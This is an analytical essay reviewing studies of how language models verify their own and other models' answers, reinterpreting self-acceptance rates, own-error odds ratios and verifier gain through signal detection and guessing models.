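The reason is that c measures the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the average right and wrong answers, and the midpoint moves when the wrong answers do. On a scale of evidence with the average right answer at zero, the average wrong answer was at −1.78 when Gemma judged its own answers in the foil test. The midpoint was therefore at −0.89, and the threshold, at −2.03, was 1.14 below it. With plausible foils, the average wrong answer was at −2.57 and the midpoint at −1.285. The threshold barely moved, to about −2.07, but it was now only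 0.78 below the midpoint.

If the threshold had stayed at −2.03, c would have been d′/2 − 2.03 in each condition. The table compares that prediction with the reported values. The TNRs are the reported ones, and the TPRs come from the formulas.

| Wrong answers shown | TNR | TPR | d′ | Reported c | c with an unmoved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 41% | 97.9% | 1.78 | −1.14 | −1.14 |
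| Plausible foils | 69% | 98.1% | 2.57 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Easy foils | 89% | 96.9% | 3.07 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Unrelated foils | 98% | 99.6% | 5.08 | −0.14 | +0.51 |

The fixed threshold predicts the reported c almost exactly for plausible foils. Gemma appears slightly stricter than predicted for easy foils and more lenient for unrelated ones. If the bias towards "Y" disappeared when answers were obviously wrong, the threshold should have been stricter for unrelated foils.

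These last two differences depend on changes of one or two points in the TPR, and the paper does not explain where those TPRs come from. GPT-4o wrote every foil to be wrong, but the scoring counted up to 8% of them as right in some conditions. The reported figures for unrelated foils are also slightly inconsistent, since a d′ of 5.08 and a c of −0.14 imply a false acceptance rate of 0.8%, while the paper reports 2%.

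The test could also miss a real shift in the threshold, because a TPR near 100% changes little even when the threshold moves a lot. Moving the threshold by almost half a standard deviation would only change the TPR from 97% to 99%. The results fit a lenient threshold that is the same for everyone's answers and does the most damage when wrong answers are plausible, but they don't prove that the threshold stayed fixed.

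### Why a model's own errors are hard to reject

Gemma still accepted 59% of its own errors and only 31% of plausible foils. A model's errors arise in a way that would produce a gap even without favouritism, so the difference may not mean that Gemma favours its own answers.

Gemma generated its answers by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step, so its wrong answers were roughly the ones it found most plausible. GPT-4o's foils were not selected by how plausible Gemma found them, so comparing the two sets of wrong answers is not a like-for-like comparison.

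A small calculation shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose Gemma can't answer a question correctly and has a 31% chance of accepting any given plausible wrong answer. If it selects the more plausible of two such answers, it has a 52% chance (1 − 0.69²) of later accepting the one it gave. With three to choose from, the chance is 67% (1 − 0.69³). The observed 59% lies between the two. Because the calculation assumes that the candidates are independent and that Gemma ranks them the same way when it answers and when it checks, it shows only that selection could produce the gap.

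Cacioli's earlier study shows how strong this selection can be. It measured the separation between reference answers and wrong ones using d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal variances. The separation was about zero for the models' own errors and between 1.7 and 3.4 for random errors.

The questions also differ, because Gemma's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while the foils covered every question, including those it could answer correctly. A model that can produce the right answer can reject a foil just because it differs from that answer. When Gemma rejected a foil and gave a new answer, that answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, so it could evidently answer most of those questions.

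This alone could account for the whole gap. Suppose Gemma answered about three-quarters of these questions correctly, as it did in the full run, and on the rest rejected plausible foils at the same 41% rate as its own errors. It would then need to reject only 78% of the plausible foils on the questions it answered correctly to reach 69% overall. Separating the foil results by whether Gemma got the question right would be a simple way to check this, but Kumaran and colleagues do not report them that way.

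Among Gemma's wrong answers, the log-probabilities from the first attempt did not predict which ones it would accept (AUROC 0.48). This is one piece of evidence against the idea that Gemma checks answers by the same plausibility it used to choose them. But the result compares chosen answers across different questions, while the selection argument is about alternative answers to the same question, and Gemma never checked the alternatives it did not choose.

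To show that a model favours its own work, a test would need wrong answers that the model didn't write but finds equally plausible, to questions it can't answer. The same concern applies to the audit in *Verification Mirage*, where models judge each other's errors without being told which model wrote them.

### Evaluating or guessing

In signal detection, a verifier has some evidence about every answer. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use a different model, in which the judge properly evaluates a share P_c of the answers and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the answer. This gives

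TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

Adding the two equations gives TPR + TNR = 1 + P_c, so P_c equals Youden's J. The probability that a guess is positive is then P_+ = (1 − TNR) / (1 − J).

Thakur and colleagues fitted this to language models that graded nine other models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The judges were given the reference answers, so their task was much easier than Gemma's. Even so, Llama-2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, so it accepted about a third of the wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69.

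All but one of the judges had a P_+ above 0.5. The exception, JudgeLM-7B, is listed at 0.19, but this is probably a mistake. With that value it would have accepted about 54% of the answers, but by the paper's own scores it accepted about 75%, compared with 70% for the human graders. A P_+ of 0.81 (1 − 0.19) would give about 73%.

For Gemma's own answers, P_c is 0.985 − 0.693, or 0.29, and P_+ is 0.693 / 0.708, or 0.98. Under the guessing model, Gemma evaluates fewer than three in ten of these answers and replies "Y" to nearly all the others. With plausible foils, P_c rises to 0.67 but P_+ is still 0.94. Under this model, as under signal detection, the bias therefore changed little between Gemma's own errors and plausible foils, and most of the difference lay in how well Gemma could tell right answers from wrong ones.

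The two models predict different TNRs for a stricter Gemma. In signal detection, a neutral threshold (c = 0) gives a TNR of Φ(1.67/2), or 80%. In the guessing model, the neutral setting is a P_+ of 0.5, which gives a TNR of 0.29 + 0.71/2, or 65%.

| Setting | TPR | TNR, signal detection | TNR, guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 98.5% | 31% | 31% |
| Somewhat stricter | 90% | 65% | 39% |
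| Neutral | 80% or 65% | 80% | 65% |

They differ because signal detection assumes that Gemma has useful evidence about the errors it accepts, but that this evidence falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A stricter threshold would catch many of those errors without rejecting an equal share of right answers. In the guessing model, Gemma can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among those it guesses on, so making it stricter lowers TPR by one point for every point it raises TNR.

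The choice between the two accounts also affects which verifier looks better. Gemma and Qwen have almost equal d′, but under the guessing model Qwen evaluates 45% of its answers and Gemma only 29%, which makes Qwen clearly the better checker of its own work. One pair of rates per verifier can't show which account is right, because both fit any such pair perfectly.

### Using graded scores to choose

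To choose between the models, a researcher needs Gemma's whole ROC curve, which requires a graded verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes how to get one from a model that checks its own answer with "True" or "False". Before replying, the model assigns a score to every possible next token. The method combines the scores for the different ways of writing "True", does the same for "False", and converts the difference between the two results into a probability that the answer is right.

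Kumaran and colleagues already have such scores for Gemma. They recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N" for each of Gemma's verdicts, but used it to predict whether Gemma would change its answer. Plotting this difference against correctness would show which column of the table is closer to the truth. The AUROC should be about 0.88 under signal detection and about 0.75 under the guessing model.

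Other graded scores favour signal detection. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli used the log-probabilities of four models' answers to two sets of factual questions as scores. With both axes on the z scale, the ROC curves were almost perfectly straight for every model on both sets (R² of at least 0.98). That fits signal detection, whereas the guessing model fitted to Gemma predicts a curve that bends sharply upwards. However, these scores come from writing answers, not checking them.

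The TriviaQA slopes in this later study ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, whereas every slope in Cacioli's first study was below 1. Both studies used three of the same four models, with the same answers. For one of these, the base version of Llama 3 8B, the slope rose from 0.78 to 1.18 between the studies. Correcting the scorer's mistakes moved the TriviaQA slopes by less than 0.05, so the change probably came mainly from how he grouped the log-probabilities. The first study divided them into 20 ranges of equal width, and the second into eight groups of equal size.

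For Gemma 3 27B, slopes between 0.78 and 1.18 would give a TNR between 77% and 84% at the point where it equals the TPR. The uncertainty about the slope therefore matters less than the choice between signal detection and guessing, which makes a 15-point difference.

Graded scores also let researchers move the threshold directly. In his first study, Cacioli tried to move it by instructing the models to be liberal or conservative. The conservative prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11, reduced d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, and made the models refuse to answer 8% to 11% of the questions.

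Some studies of graded confidence use meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence ratings separate a person's or model's right decisions from its wrong ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies it to language models that report confidence on different scales. Cacioli abandoned it for trivia because it requires a choice between two alternatives, which open questions don't offer. When he forced his data into that form, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ came out near 1 almost automatically. A "Y" or "N" verdict is a choice between two alternatives, so his objection would not apply to confidence in the verdict itself.

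Gemma was asked the question in only one form, so part of its bias may be towards the letter "Y" rather than the judgment "correct". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the two kinds of bias by asking ten models about moral dilemmas in logically equivalent forms, with the wording and the order of the options reversed. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the words and their position.

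Gemma's leaning towards "Y" or "N" varies with the task, which a constant preference for "Y" would not explain by itself. Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma label pairs of statements from the MNLI dataset as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and then asked it for the same "Y" or "N" verdict. On the neutral cases, it confirmed only 54.7% of its right labels and 33.9% of its wrong ones (d′ 0.53, c 0.15), so it leaned slightly towards "N". On the entailment and contradiction cases, it confirmed nearly all its labels.

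### What Gemma's confidence and activations add

Gemma stated its confidence before it saw the verification prompt. Among its wrong answers, those it later accepted tended to have higher confidence than those it later flagged, with an AUROC of 0.74 in one analysis and 0.70 in another. Confidence therefore predicts Gemma's verdict, which is different from predicting whether the answer is right. A score adds information to the verdict only if it separates right answers from wrong ones that received the same verdict.

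Among the answers that Gemma accepted, the right ones had higher average confidence than the wrong ones. This favours signal detection over the simple guessing model, at least for this task, because it means that Gemma had some evidence about the errors it accepted. On the neutral MNLI cases, however, the wrong labels that Gemma accepted had higher average confidence than the right ones.

The log-probabilities of the answers may contain information that the verdict doesn't use. They predicted whether Gemma's first answer was right slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74), but they were useless for predicting which errors it would flag. The first result also weakens part of Kumaran and colleagues' theoretical argument, which is that a model can't detect its errors from the signal that produced the answer because that signal always favours the answer it chose.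 The chosen answer can still have a low probability, and given the AUROC of 0.76, a low probability is a useful warning of an error.

At the third prompt, which also showed the model its own verdict, the model sometimes changed answers it had just accepted. Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Qwen changed about 127 of the 732 wrong answers it had accepted, but only 13 of about 1,945 right ones. Counting each of these changes as a rejection would raise Qwen's TNR from 49.6% to about 58% and lower its TPR by less than a point.

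Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They used the activations at the newline directly after the answer, which can't depend on the later request to verify because a language model processes text from left to right. The probe predicted which of Gemma's wrong answers the model would flag with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for confidence and log-probabilities together, which indicates that the verdict was largely set before the request to verify.

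Kumaran and colleagues trained the probe to predict Gemma's verdict, so even a perfect probe would reproduce Gemma's 69% false acceptance rate. Its high AUROC therefore does not mean that it could find 96% of Gemma's errors. A separate probe, trained to predict whether a changed answer would be right, is better evidence of information that the verdict lacks. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, this probe's AUROC was 0.61, while Gemma's confidence, log-probabilities and strength of verdict together did no better than chance. On the neutral MNLI cases, the corresponding probe's AUROC was 0.86.

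Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses the activations at the newline by replacing the answer in the verification prompt with an uninformative average. On 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at only the newline, in one of the middle layers, raised it to 0.89. Erasing the newline's activations while leaving the answer intact had no effect, so the same information must also reach the verdict from elsewhere, probably the last token of the answer.

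A developer could use such a probe to decide when a model should try again, but the probe may need retraining for each task. The one trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.59 on MNLI, although one trained on MNLI reached 0.93 on trivia. Probes for whether a changed answer would be right did little better than chance when transferred between the two tasks in either direction.

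## Medical image questions and the audit of a model's own errors

Gemma judged its own answers and foils that GPT-4o had written for the test, so the two sets of wrong answers differed in more than their author. A fairer comparison uses mistakes that several models made when answering the same questions. Jin, Zhao and colleagues collected such mistakes for *Verification Mirage*, their study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The questions are about medical images and come from five public datasets. The first version of their audit, VeriMap, appeared in May 2026 and could not distinguish a model's tendency to favour its own mistakes from a tendency to accept any answer. A redesigned version that appeared in November largely could.

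The November version covers six small open models, three general (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three specialised in medicine (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). Each model answered the questions concisely. In a fresh context, a verifier saw the image, the question and a "Proposed Answer", with no indication of its source, and replied "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" with a confidence and a short explanation. A language model marked the answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its marks.

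When the models checked their own work, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, averaged over models (the paper's figures by dataset average 72.9%). Their mean balanced accuracy was 55.2%, which implies that they accepted about 81% of their right answers. Youden's J was therefore only about 0.10.

Most of the answers here were wrong, unlike in the programming and trivia studies. In a sample of 6,000, 41.2% were right, so a verifier that rejected every answer would be 58.8% accurate. A verifier with the average rates would be about 51% accurate.

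The next table gives each model's reported false acceptance and balanced accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, and the values derived from them.

| Verifier | Own right answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 64.0% | 46.4% | 58.8% | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.3% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| Lingshu | 80.2% | 66.8% | 56.7% | 0.42 | −0.64 |
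| MedGemma | 83.1% | 77.4% | 52.9% | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| Gemma-4 | 93.3% | 86.9% | 53.2% | 0.38 | −1.31 |
| HuatuoGPT | 97.2% | 91.9% | 52.7% | 0.52 | −1.66 |

All six models were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The highest d′ was less than a third of the 1.67 that Gemma 3 27B reached on trivia. The models differed much more in their threshold for accepting an answer. HuatuoGPT accepted its own errors at almost twice the rate Phi-4 did, but its d′ was no lower. Small differences in d′ mean little because the rates are averages over datasets of very different difficulty.

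### Bias scores that rise with difficulty

The May version plotted accuracy, which it called "discrimination capability", against three measures of "agreement bias". One was the false acceptance rate. The other two were

Bias = (FP − FN) / N

D-Skew = (FP − FN)² / [FP² + FN² + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)]

where FP and FN are the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, TP and TN are the numbers of correct acceptances and correct rejections, and N is the total.

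Both measures come from *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which had models score and then revise their own translations, short texts and mathematics solutions. Bias is the average of the model's score minus the true score. If a verdict counts as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", Bias becomes (FP − FN)/N, and distance skewness, which measures how lopsided the errors are around zero, becomes the D-Skew formula.

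Xu and colleagues called what they measured "self-bias", a model's tendency to favour its own output. GPT-4, for instance, scored its first translations from Yoruba 8.1 points higher than a human rater did on a 25-point scale. But a model that overrated everyone's translations equally would produce the same gap.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that judge medical answers, shows that the choice of measure can change how biased a judge appears. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated the scores of its own answers more than any other judge except Gemini Flash, yet it preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons. Its answers were so weak that even with inflated scores they ended up near the bottom of its ranking. A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to interpret without knowing how other judges rated the same answers.

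A further problem with VeriMap's Bias and D-Skew is that both depend on how many answers are wrong. A verifier that accepts everything makes no false rejections and falsely accepts every wrong answer, so its error rate, Bias and D-Skew all equal the share of wrong answers. On a plot of error against Bias, it would move up a straight line as the questions got harder, even though its behaviour never changed.

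A less extreme verifier shows the same pattern. The table assumes a TPR of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 70% throughout.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Verifier's error rate | Bias | D-Skew | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 70% |

The published results follow this pattern closely. The models' average Bias was 16 points on SLAKE, the easiest dataset, and 54 on MedXpert-QA, which contains expert-level questions. The false acceptance rate rose much less, from 68% to 76%. The averages imply that roughly 36% of the answers were wrong on SLAKE and 77% on MedXpert-QA. If only 36% had been wrong on MedXpert-QA, with its TPR and false acceptance rate unchanged, its Bias would have been about 14 points, slightly lower than on SLAKE. The extra Bias on MedXpert-QA therefore came from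 the larger share of wrong answers, not from the higher false acceptance rate.

In the November version, Jin and colleagues tested the relation statistically across all 30 combinations of model and dataset. For every ten-point rise in verifier error, Bias rose by 12.3 points and D-Skew by 12.9 (both p < .001). For the unchanging verifier in the table, Bias would rise by 13.3 points and false acceptance would not rise at all. The observed rise in false acceptance was 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .116). A positive slope for false acceptance would be weak evidence anyway, because false acceptances are part of the error rate.

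The November version states that Bias and D-Skew summarize the same four counts as accuracy, and it compares methods mainly by balanced accuracy.

### The odds ratio of 57

The May version also reported that the odds of a verifier error were 57 times as high when the generator's answer was wrong as when it was right. The November figure is 56.2, with a 95% interval from 51.1 to 61.9. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3.) A ratio this large might seem to mean that the generator and the verifier fail together because they are the same model. But it follows directly from the two acceptance rates:

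odds ratio = [false acceptance rate / (1 − false acceptance rate)] × [TPR / (1 − TPR)]

The verifier in the last table has odds of 2.33 for accepting a wrong answer and 9 for accepting a right one, which gives an odds ratio of 21. It treats every author alike, so the ratio can't be due to authorship.

Because the formula multiplies the two odds, the ratio rises whenever a verifier becomes more likely to accept either right or wrong answers. A program that accepted 88.2% of answers at random would score about 56. Dividing the odds of accepting right answers by the odds of accepting wrong ones would instead measure how well the verifier tells them apart. The random program would then score 1, which means its decisions give no information about whether an answer is right.

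The rates for individual models confirm that the ratio varies mostly with the threshold. Phi-4 and HuatuoGPT have similar values of d′, but their rates imply a ratio of about 1.5 for Phi-4 and about 400 for HuatuoGPT.

### Replacing the verifier with another model

The May version included one comparison that involved authorship. When other models verified the answers, false acceptance fell by about 12 to 20 percentage points, but the verifiers' overall error fell by only 2 to 5 points.

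The gap between these figures suggests that the other models also rejected more right answers. Suppose 60% of the answers were wrong. A 12-point fall in false acceptance would by itself reduce the error rate by 7.2 points. If the error rate fell by only 2 points, the TPR must have dropped by 13 points, which would cancel the benefit in Youden's J. If false acceptance fell by 20 points and the error rate by 5, the TPR must have dropped by 17.5 points, and J would have risen by only 0.025.

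Even the fall in false acceptance did not establish an own-error effect. The new verifier didn't write the answer, but it also has its own threshold for accepting one. If Phi-4 replaced HuatuoGPT as the verifier of HuatuoGPT's answers, false acceptance would probably fall a long way simply because Phi-4 is stricter. A fair test has to keep the verifier the same and change the model that writes the answers.

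### Six models judge one another's mistakes

For the November version, Jin and colleagues kept only the wrong answers and gave each one, with identical text and the same prompt, to all six verifiers. There were 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions, which produced 122,364 verdicts.

The results for each dataset form a six-by-six grid of generators and verifiers. On the diagonal, each model judges its own answers. The other 30 cells show how readily each verifier accepts other models' mistakes, and how readily other verifiers accept each generator's mistakes. We can use these cells to predict what the diagonal would be if authorship made no difference. The own-error effect is the amount by which the actual diagonal exceeds this prediction.

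Jin and colleagues made this comparison with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own-error term + random effects

The verifier term measures how lenient a verifier is, and the generator term measures how convincing a model's mistakes are to all verifiers. Each verifier also has a separate own-error term, which applies only when it judges its own answers. The random effects allow acceptance to vary between questions, between answers, and between verifiers on the same question.

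For example, suppose a verifier accepts 60% of typical wrong answers, or odds of 1.5. Suppose also that its own mistakes are unusually convincing, so every verifier's odds of accepting them are 1.5 times as high. We would then expect it to accept its own mistakes at odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. If it actually accepts 84% of them, the odds are 5.25, and the own-error odds ratio is 5.25 / 2.25, or 2.33. Without the generator term, the ratio would have been 3.5.

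All six verifiers had an odds ratio clearly above 1, with p < .001 after correction for testing six models. The right-hand column shows how each ratio would change a verifier's chance of accepting an answer if that chance were otherwise 60%.

| Verifier | Own-error odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance of acceptance, up from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 78% |
| Phi-4 | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 78% |
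| Qwen3-VL | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 87% |
| Gemma-4 | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 89% |
| MedGemma | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 93% |

The ranking does not follow leniency. Phi-4 was the strictest verifier and HuatuoGPT the most lenient, but MedGemma had the largest own-error effect.

### From odds ratios to acceptance rates

The increases from 60% to between 78% and 93% apply to a single answer, not to a verifier's average rate. The regression compares answers after adjusting for differences between questions, and some wrong answers are so convincing or so implausible that which model wrote them could hardly change the verdict.

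Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 95% chance of acceptance and the other half have a 25% chance, so the average is again 60%. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises the two chances to 99.4% and 74%, so the average becomes 87% instead of 93%. An odds ratio calculated from the averages would be 4.3. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the average to 71% instead of 78%.

Statisticians know this problem from medical trials. *Creation of Interpretable Summary Measures in Displaying Results from Mixed-effects Logit Models* explains that the coefficient from such a regression converts into an ordinary odds ratio only if the calculation also averages over the random effects. *Making apples from oranges* points out that adjusting for any variable that predicts the outcome changes the odds ratio, even in a perfect randomised trial. In its example, a treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, but because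 the patients' starting odds vary enormously, the odds ratio calculated from the overall proportions is only about 1.6.

MedGemma accepted 77.4% of its own errors. If 8.53 were an ordinary odds ratio, MedGemma would accept only about 29% of comparable errors by other models, a gap of 49 points, but the gap was 13 points in a smaller test that measured it directly. For Gemma-4, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT, the same conversion gives a gap within five points of the measured one.

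The adjustment probably also helps explain why the other odds ratio, for verifier errors on wrong versus right answers, was as high as 56.2, even though the average acceptance rates of 81% and 71% imply a ratio of only about 11.

### Does the preference extend to right answers?

A verifier might accept its own mistakes more often because it is biased toward everything it writes. To check this, Jin and colleagues included right answers in the smaller test. They took 20 right and 20 wrong answers from each model on each dataset, 1,200 in total, and had all six verifiers judge them again without labels showing which model wrote them.

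The table shows how many percentage points more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, adjusted for differences between verifiers, generators and datasets. The last column compares each verifier's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for its own right ones on the odds scale, where 1 means the two are equally strong.

| Verifier | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio on the odds scale |
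|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | +0.8 (−12.7 to 14.3) | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | +26.0 (11.3 to 40.7) | 3.52 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 (−21.1 to 6.9) | 0.72 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 (−14.4 to 12.4) | 0.82 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | +13.9 (3.3 to 24.5) | 1.66 |
| HuatuoGPT | 18.1 | 8.1 | +10.0 (3.5 to 16.6) | 0.99 |
| Average | 17.6 | 10.5 | +7.1 (2.2 to 12.0) | |

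The models preferred their own answers whether those answers were right or wrong, but the preference was 7.1 points larger when they were wrong. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for a model's own output can't fully explain the own-error effect.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because verifiers accept most right answers whoever wrote them, which leaves little room for a preference for their own answers to raise the rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of other models' right answers and 70% of their wrong ones, and its odds of accepting an answer, right or wrong, triple when it wrote the answer itself. It would then accept 96.4% of its own right answers and 87.5% of its own wrong ones, increases of 6.4 and 17.5 points. The increase for wrong answers is 11 points larger, even though the preference is equally strong on the odds scale.

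HuatuoGPT fits this description almost exactly, with a difference of 10 points and a ratio of 0.99. No single verifier's ratio was statistically significant after correction. Gemma-4 came closest (p = .09), and it also accounts for most of the average difference, which would be 3.3 points without it. The evidence that own-source preference is specific to errors therefore comes largely from Gemma-4.

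The 7.1 points have a practical meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. When an average verifier from this group judges other models' answers instead of its own, its false acceptance rate falls by 17.6 points and its TPR by 10.5. Youden's J therefore rises by 0.07, and balanced accuracy by about 3.5 points. With 60% of the answers wrong, the error rate would fall by about 6 points, a little more than the 2 to 5 points in the May version. Another model catches noticeably more mistakes, but it also rejects more right answers, and that increase is more than half as large in percentage points.

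### Shared ignorance and familiar wording

General leniency can't explain the own-error odds ratios, because the crossed design compares verdicts by the same verifier. The design also accounts for the possibility that some models make mistakes that every verifier finds convincing. A visible label can't be the cause either, because the prompt never included the name of the model that wrote the answer.

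Shared ignorance could still explain these odds ratios, because a verifier with no preference for its own work could produce similar ones. Suppose it accepts 80% of the wrong answers that match the one it would give, and 50% of the others. If 40% of other models' mistakes match its own, it accepts 62% of their mistakes and 80% of its own, an odds ratio of about 2.5. If it accepts 95% of the matching mistakes and 40% of the others, with the same overlap, the ratio is nearly 12, higher than MedGemma's.

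A separate test gives some support to this explanation. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same mistake or gave a compatible answer about three-quarters of the time.

Shared ignorance could also explain why a verifier prefers its own right answers to those of other models. Other models' right answers, unlike its own, include some to questions that the verifier got wrong, and it may reject those because they contradict what it believes. A preference for its own answers, both right and wrong, is therefore no evidence that a model favours its own authorship.

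The regression's random effects don't remove this difficulty. They account for a verifier being more lenient on some questions than on others, but they assume that this leniency is unrelated to who wrote the answer. As with Gemma's foils, some of the other models' mistakes are on questions that the verifier answered correctly, and those are easier for it to spot.

A better test would use only the questions that the verifier got wrong, and compare its answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers this way, example by example, instead of choosing models with similar overall ability. VeriMap should have enough data for this, because the six models together gave an average of 4.4 wrong answers to each of the 4,646 questions. The verifier might still show some preference for its own answers, since a model tends to give the wrong answer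 that it finds most plausible.

Yes-or-no questions offer a stricter test because every model that gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, though perhaps in different words. Any own-error effect that remained on the same questions would have to come from the wording. If the wording were also identical, a verifier that gives consistent verdicts could not show any effect.

Hiding the author's name also does not rule out wording as a cause, because a judge can favour familiar text without recognising it as its own. The prompt asked for concise answers, which leaves less room for style, but Jin and colleagues list answer style alongside shared blind spots as a possible cause.

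The choice of models may also affect the size of the odds ratios. Google developed both Gemma-4 and MedGemma, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share more mistakes. If that holds here, many of the "other" mistakes these two verifiers judged resembled their own, which would make their own-error effects look smaller. They still had the two largest odds ratios of the six.

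## Models checking themselves, their relatives and other families

The medical audit covered six small models and one kind of question. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They asked whether a model's answers benefit most when checked by the model itself, by another model in its family or by a model from a different family.

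The benchmarks include logic puzzles (Sudoku and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula), matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), and multiple-choice tests of common sense and academic knowledge (CSQA, GPQA and two parts of MMLU). Each model solved the problems and also acted as a teacher marking "a student's answer", reasoning step by step before giving its verdict. The main comparisons use 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families that had further training after pretraining. The other 16 are base models, which had only pretraining.

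In some of the "cross-family" pairs, both models derive from Qwen, because the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model.

### Verifier gain

In rejection sampling, a solver keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues measure how much this should help with verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

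Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier has a TPR of 90%. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If its false acceptance rate is 70%, it also accepts 28 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision is then 54 out of 82, or 65.9%, and the gain is 5.9 points. With a false acceptance rate of 30%, it accepts only 12 wrong answers, precision rises to 81.8% and the gain is 21.8 points.

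If s is the solver's accuracy, the definition simplifies to

verifier gain = s × (1 − s) × J / share of answers accepted

Gain is therefore zero whenever J is zero, which makes it a much better score than accuracy. But gain also depends on how often the solver is right. The verifier with the 70% false acceptance rate would add only 1.1 points to a solver that is right 95% of the time.

A verifier can also achieve a high gain by being strict. One that accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has a J of only 0.09, yet it would add 33.8 points to the accuracy of the solver that is right 60% of the time. The solver would need about 16 attempts per question to get an answer accepted.

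A less obvious weakness of the formula is that it treats all questions alike. Suppose the solver always gets the same 60% of questions right and the same 40% wrong. The formula still predicts a gain from resampling, but there is none, because every new answer to a hard question is also wrong and the verifier eventually accepts one. Lu and colleagues compared the predicted gains with those from actual rejection sampling for 12 models, allowing up to nine attempts per question. The trends matched, though the results were noisy where gains were small. The formula is exact for a system that withholds rejected answers instead of replacing them.

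### Kinship or strength?

Gains from verification were smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger when they checked relatives and largest when they checked other families. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they accepted wrong answers from themselves and their relatives more often than weaker solvers did, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the strongest solvers, gained almost nothing from checking their own work.

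Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and their families. But their comparison changes the solver's strength along with its identity. When a strong model checks itself, all the answers come from a strong solver, but when it checks other families, they come from a mixture of strong and weak solvers that is roughly the same for every verifier. If strong solvers make mistakes that are hard for any verifier to spot, strong models would accept more wrong answers from themselves than from other families even without bias.

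Strong solvers do seem to make such mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. To compare TNRs fairly, they kept only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and drew one wrong answer per generator for each problem. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all verifiers, including two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, showed a similar decline as generators became stronger, while the TPR rose slightly.

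One possible reason, based on the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, is that weak models' wrong solutions often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the decline, much as scoring mistakes could for Gemma, and the rule for selecting problems would tend to keep questions with wrong keys. But for faulty keys to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, about three-quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be right, which seems implausible. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B are also related, so this pair alone can't show whether the decline comes from strength or from that relationship. The same decline among unrelated verifiers is better evidence that strength matters.

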